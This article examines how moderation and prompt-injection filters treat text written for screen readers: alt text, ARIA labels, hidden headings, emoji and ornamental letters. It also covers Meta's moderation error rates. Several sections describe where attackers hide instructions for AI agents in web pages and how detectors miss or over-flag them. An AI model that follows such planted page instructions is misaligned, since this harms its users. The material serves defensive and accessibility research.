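The number of appeals gives a better idea of the possible range of error rates. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 511,211 posts in the EU under its rules on dangerous people and organizations, about 71% of them automatically. Users appealed 86,075 times, and Meta restored 35,083 posts, or 41% of those appealed, compared with 12% for hateful conduct. If every removal that nobody appealed was right, about 7% of the removals were mistakes. If the unappealed removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, 41% were mistakes. The true rate is probably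 in between, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case. Some of the appeals concern earlier removals, so both estimates are approximate.

Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body. These bodies sent Meta 491 decisions about Facebook in the same period and sided against the company in 295, but Meta implemented only 32% of the decisions.

The number of reviewers is falling as Meta shifts work to AI systems. The 2025 table adds up to 7,932, and Drecksler reports about 5,900 for the EU in August 2026. Newer models may understand dialects better than the old classifiers did, and Meta says they make fewer mistakes in its tests, but its published accuracy figures do not show whether this is true for Moroccan or Yemeni Arabic.

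The law covers only the EU's 24 official languages, which do not include Arabic, although millions of people in the EU speak it. For EU posts in other languages, Meta says only that it has additional reviewers. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared several platforms' reviewer numbers with estimates of how much people post, and found that Arabic had far fewer reviewers than English for the same amount of content.

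Meta already calculates a reversal rate for Maltese and Irish because the law requires it. It could do the same for Arabic. A separate rate for each large dialect would show whether sending posts to reviewers who speak the writer's dialect reduces mistakes.

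## Text written for screen readers

Meta's classifiers made mistakes about posts that everyone could see. Some newer filters, built to protect AI models from prompt injection, treat text as suspect because sighted people can't see it, even though blind people depend on such text.

### How a screen reader gets its words

A browser uses a page's code to build both the picture on the screen and an accessibility tree, which lists the page's parts with their roles, names and states. In *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide from Google's Chrome team, Kulikowski and More call the tree the page's "semantic summary". Screen readers take most of their words from the tree and turn them into speech or braille.

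An image usually gets its name in the tree from alt text, a description that the page's author writes into the code. A button that shows only an icon can get its name from ARIA, a set of attributes for labels and roles from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2*, a draft standard, specifies how a browser determines the name when there are several candidates. For example, an ARIA label takes precedence over the words inside a button.

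Developers can also hide ordinary text visually while keeping it in the accessibility tree. Stanford University's *Screen Reader-Only Content* gives a style rule that puts the text in a box one pixel wide and clips the rest. User Agent Man's *Screen Reader Only Text* lists typical uses, such as headings that help people navigate a page and words that explain crossed-out text.

An online pharmacy's basket with one inhaler in it might use all of these.

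| What a sighted customer sees | What the code adds | What a screen reader says |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of an inhaler | Alt text | "Image, blue inhaler, 100 micrograms" |
| £12 crossed out, then £9 | Clipped words before each price | "Old price £12, new price £9" |
| A bin icon | An ARIA label | "Remove inhaler from basket, button" |
| Items grouped in a box | A clipped heading | "Heading, your basket" |

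All the added text tells a blind customer something that a sighted one can see. WebAIM, an American accessibility organization, recommends using hidden text only for this purpose. It notes that many screen reader users have some vision and that what they hear should match what they see.

### Why filters suspect hidden text

Attackers do plant instructions for AI models in web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, checked the matches, and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The search could find only wording close to those phrases, so the true number is probably higher. Even so, such pages are rare, while image descriptions and labels are common.

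Researchers who look for hidden instructions sometimes count text written for screen readers as hidden text. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) compared the pages that sites send to AI agents with those they send to an ordinary browser. It counted image descriptions and titles as "hidden" text, along with code comments and invisible characters. This caused no false alarms about descriptions, because the study looked for text that only the agent received, and sites normally send everyone the same descriptions. It found text written for AI systems and withheld from browsers on four of 4,705 popular sites.

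A filter that deletes all text written for screen readers does more damage. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tests defenses for AI systems that answer questions from web pages, and lists alt text and ARIA among the places an attacker might put instructions. One defense removes or neutralizes hidden text, off-screen text and "risky attributes", and keeps visible text. Another applies NFKC, the stronger form of normalization, and deletes zero-width characters. With both on, the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. Guo and Wei call this drop negligible, but acknowledge that the cleaning may make a system miss relevant text.

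They did not measure what happened to accessible text. If two questions in a hundred depended on image descriptions and a filter deleted every description, the average would fall by the same two points.

### What GitHub's server keeps

GitHub's MCP server, which passes issues and pull requests to AI agents, has a less strict rule. It deletes invisible characters, then checks the text against a list of permitted HTML. In the copy of the filter that Glama hosts, the list has 29 tags, including those for headings, lists, tables, links and images. Links keep their addresses, and images keep their addresses, descriptions and titles. The server deletes ARIA labels and roles because they are not on the list.

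The filter also deletes the attribute that gives a passage's language. NV Access' *NVDA 2026.1.1 User Guide*, the manual for a free Windows screen reader, explains that NVDA switches to a suitable voice by default when text specifies its language. If an agent overwrote an issue written in English and Persian with a cleaned copy, a blind reader might hear the Persian part in an English voice.

Keeping alt text is sensible, and it is apparently deliberate because the code names alt text explicitly. An attacker could write instructions in alt text as easily as in an ARIA label, and nothing in the code explains why GitHub trusts one more than the other.

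A filter that deletes tags normally leaves the words between them, so text clipped from view survives. A label is lost because it is part of the tag itself. If a developer pasted the code of a pharmacy website's basket into an issue, the filter would delete any labels in it.

| Part of the page | After a filter that deletes all unseen text | After GitHub's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | An image with no description | An image with its description |
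| Prices | £12 £9 | Old price £12, new price £9 |
| Bin button | A button with no name | No button and no label |
| Hidden heading | Nothing | The heading |

The tag for crossed-out text is not on GitHub's list either, so £12 appears without the line through it and looks like a current price. The agent can then identify it as the old price only from the words written for blind customers.

Most people write issues in Markdown, a simpler notation that has image descriptions but no ARIA labels, so the rule seldom matters in ordinary issues. It matters in accessibility reports, which often include HTML samples, because the filter makes no exception for samples. If a report contrasts a faulty close button with a corrected one labeled "Close", the agent sees the same × twice. It would have to rely on the writer's explanation or look up the original code in the project.

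The server filters code samples in Markdown for a similar reason. A writer can put a note after the marks that open a sample, and GitHub's website doesn't display it. The filter keeps a single word such as "python", which names the programming language, but deletes a note that contains a space.

### What an agent's blind user would lose

Suppose a blind customer asks an agent for an inhaler's strength and price, then asks it to remove the inhaler from the basket. If a strict filter has removed the page's screen-reader text, the agent finds no strength, two prices and an unlabeled button. It may report these problems or guess.

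An agent that also looks at a screenshot would do better, because it could see the line through £12 and recognize the bin icon. Kulikowski and More explain that agents can use screenshots, the page's code or the accessibility tree, and that analyzing screenshots can be slow and expensive. Microsoft's Playwright MCP, a tool that lets AI models control a browser, gives them the accessibility tree instead of screenshots, according to SitePoint's *This metrics tool terrifies bad developers*. A model could also describe the photo, but it can't read a strength the photo doesn't show. *Tracking and Exploring AI and Accessibility* (Ran, 2026), a proposal to a W3C group, lists invented details in AI descriptions as a problem to address.

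The filter changes only the agent's copy, so the customer can still check the basket with a screen reader. This limits the harm, but the customer then has to do the work that the agent was supposed to save. Some people will use an agent because a site works badly with their screen reader. In iAccessibility's *Accessibility Review of OpenAI's New Atlas Browser on Mac*, the reviewer couldn't write an email in Gmail with a screen reader, because it gave no feedback on what was typed. The reviewer liked the browser's offer to summarize unread emails and thought such suggestions could make daily tasks much faster for screen reader users.

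Nobody appears to have measured how often filters remove text written for screen readers, so the case against deleting it rests on how the filters work and on their code and documentation. A first measurement would be fairly easy. Google's *Accessibility for agents* describes an audit in Lighthouse, Google's page-checking tool, that helps developers check that a page's accessibility tree is complete. Someone could run the audit on a few thousand pages before and after filtering and count the images and buttons that lost their names.

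### Requests for more labels

While some filters delete labels, AI companies have been asking website owners to write more of them. In *Publishers and Developers*, OpenAI told developers that its Atlas browser used "the same labels and roles that support screen readers" to interpret a page, and asked them to label buttons, menus and forms. OpenAI has since discontinued the browser (*ChatGPT Atlas retirement*). Google gives similar advice and says a missing label can stop an agent as well as a person with a visual disability. Kulikowski and More add that everything they recommend for agents also makes sites better for humans.

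That holds as long as people write labels for people. In *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, subtitled "Making the Web Worse", Roselli (2025) criticized OpenAI's advice. Companies may fill labels with text meant to influence agents, as many once filled pages with keywords for search engines. Screen reader users would then have to listen to that text, and filter makers would have a better reason to delete labels.

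W3C's accessibility groups have discussed both the benefits and the risks of machines using accessibility information. W3C's *Stronger Together* (2025) records a session that presented agents and accessible websites as a good match. By the following June, the minutes of W3C's *APA Weekly Teleconference* (2026) show, people had objected to adding more information to the accessibility tree because machines, rather than assistive technology, might use it. At the same meeting, a participant described people who put false text into subtitle files to protect their work from AI, which ruins the subtitles for anyone who needs them. Ran also proposes caution about how machines use accessibility attributes.

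Giving agents a separate channel could ease the conflict. WebMCP, a proposed standard that Chrome already supports on a trial basis, lets a site describe its functions to agents directly. At a July meeting, W3C (2026) discussed it as an alternative to simulated clicks and "digging through the accessibility tree". A filter could then be strict about what arrives through WebMCP and more lenient with labels. This would take years to help much, because agents will keep reading ordinary pages as long as most sites offer nothing else.

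### Narrower rules for hidden text

A filter could first check whether a screen reader would read the text. Screen readers normally skip code comments and passages that a page hides from everybody, so deleting these does blind visitors little harm. Deleting them would also remove many planted instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% of such instructions in parts of a page's data that a browser doesn't display, such as comments, headers and metadata, and screen readers ignore most of these parts. The filter would need to work out the names of buttons and images before deleting anything, because ARIA can use a fully hidden passage as a label for another element.

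For the remaining hidden text, a filter could also look at the wording. Mimecast, an email security company, does this because legitimate email is full of hidden text, including accessibility markup, and flagging all of it would "drown analysts in false positives" (*Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion*). It compares the hidden text with known attacks and considers who sent it.

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that flags text only when it is both worded like an instruction to an AI model and hidden. It works in three steps:

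1. It compares each passage with a short list of suspicious phrases, using a small language model that also recognizes similar wording.
2. If a passage matches, it makes an image of the part of the page where the passage should appear and reads the words in the image.
3. It reports the suspicious words that are missing from the image.

The clipped words "Old price" would fail the visibility check, but the tool runs that check only on text that resembles a suspicious phrase, and these words don't. Murray tested the tool on 3,402 documents and reports a false positive rate of about 0.092%, or one document in about 1,100. Many of the documents were academic papers, theses and CVs, which contain much less screen reader text than a shop's website. The tool also examines ordinary text but not attributes, so the result doesn't cover image descriptions or ARIA labels.

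Using a large AI model as the judge currently causes many more false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on harmless web pages in several forms, including the accessibility tree.

| Detector | Harmless pages flagged, HTML | Harmless pages flagged, accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model trained for the task | 1.35% | 5.77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.03% | 4.84% |
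| GPT-6 Astra | 14.32% | 13.82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.71% | 17.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.92% | 71.10% |

The accessibility tree did not consistently cause more false alarms than HTML, although the small model's rate rose fourfold. The test counted alarms by whole page, so it can't show whether a label or a hidden heading set off any of them. Hidden help text such as "Press Escape to close this window" could plausibly confuse a detector, because it is an instruction that sighted people don't see.

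Even the lowest false positive rate in the table is high for such a rare threat. If only one page in 124,000 contained a planted instruction, a detector with a false positive rate of 1.35% would flag about 1,700 harmless pages for each page that contained one. The real ratio may be lower, because the harmless pages in the test were copies of attacked pages with the attack removed, and ordinary pages are probably easier to classify. An operator could also delete only the suspicious passage instead of blocking the page, so the user would lose only one label in a false alarm.

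### Emoji read aloud

Filters also affect how text sounds. A screen reader announces an emoji by looking up its description. NVDA uses descriptions from the Unicode Consortium. JAWS, a commercial screen reader, has its own file of descriptions and inserts them just before the text goes to the speech software, according to HTML5 Accessibility.

A screen reader that recognizes a family emoji can announce it as one family. If a filter has deleted the joiners inside the emoji, as GitHub's Agentic Workflows does, the screen reader announces each person separately. A sighted reader can still take in the row at a glance, but a listener has to wait through four descriptions for a family of four, or 20 for a post with five such families. EmojiFYI's *Emoji Accessibility Guide* warns that some screen reader versions may read even an intact family as separate emoji, so a filter isn't always the cause.

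Screen readers can similarly misread emoji skin tones, because the tone is a separate character after the emoji. A tester on a WordPress ticket reported that Apple's VoiceOver announced the tone in WordPress's own version of the emoji as "Emoji modifier fitzpatrick type", which the tester called "a bit annoying and not useful at all". On the same system, VoiceOver read the original emoji characters correctly.

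### Ornamental letters

Many social networks don't offer bold or italic type, so people imitate it with letters that Unicode includes for mathematics. The bold 𝐡, for example, is U+1D421, a different character from the ordinary h. Roselli (2021), in *Reference*, recorded how six combinations of screen reader and browser read a tweet written partly in such letters. NVDA, Microsoft's Narrator and VoiceOver on the iPhone skipped them without notice. JAWS and VoiceOver on the Mac read out a long name for every letter, so SALE would take 24 words, beginning with "mathematical sans serif bold capital S". Only Android's TalkBack read them as ordinary words.

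NFKC normalization turns 𝐡 into h, so a filter can find a banned word written in ornamental letters and a screen reader can pronounce it. NVDA's *Add Unicode Normalization to speech and braille* introduced normalization as an option that users had to switch on. In version 2026.1.1, it is on by default for speech and off for braille. NVDA normalizes only what it speaks or sends to a braille display, so the text on the page doesn't change.

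NFKC does not convert some decorative letters to plain ones, such as the white capitals in dark squares. NVDA read these by their full names or skipped them until NVDA's *Normalize decorative Unicode letters not handled by NFKC* added a table that maps each one to a plain letter. A security filter that relies on NFKC alone also misses these letters, and could fix this by applying the same table to a copy of the text and searching that copy.

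Normalization also causes errors in speech. *Acute accent lost from speech output* (Laasala, 2026) contains a user's report that NVDA read "it´s" as "it s". The writer had typed a free-standing acute accent instead of an apostrophe, and NFKC splits that character into a space and a combining accent. Users can switch normalization off, or have NVDA say "normalized" after each altered character when they move through text letter by letter.
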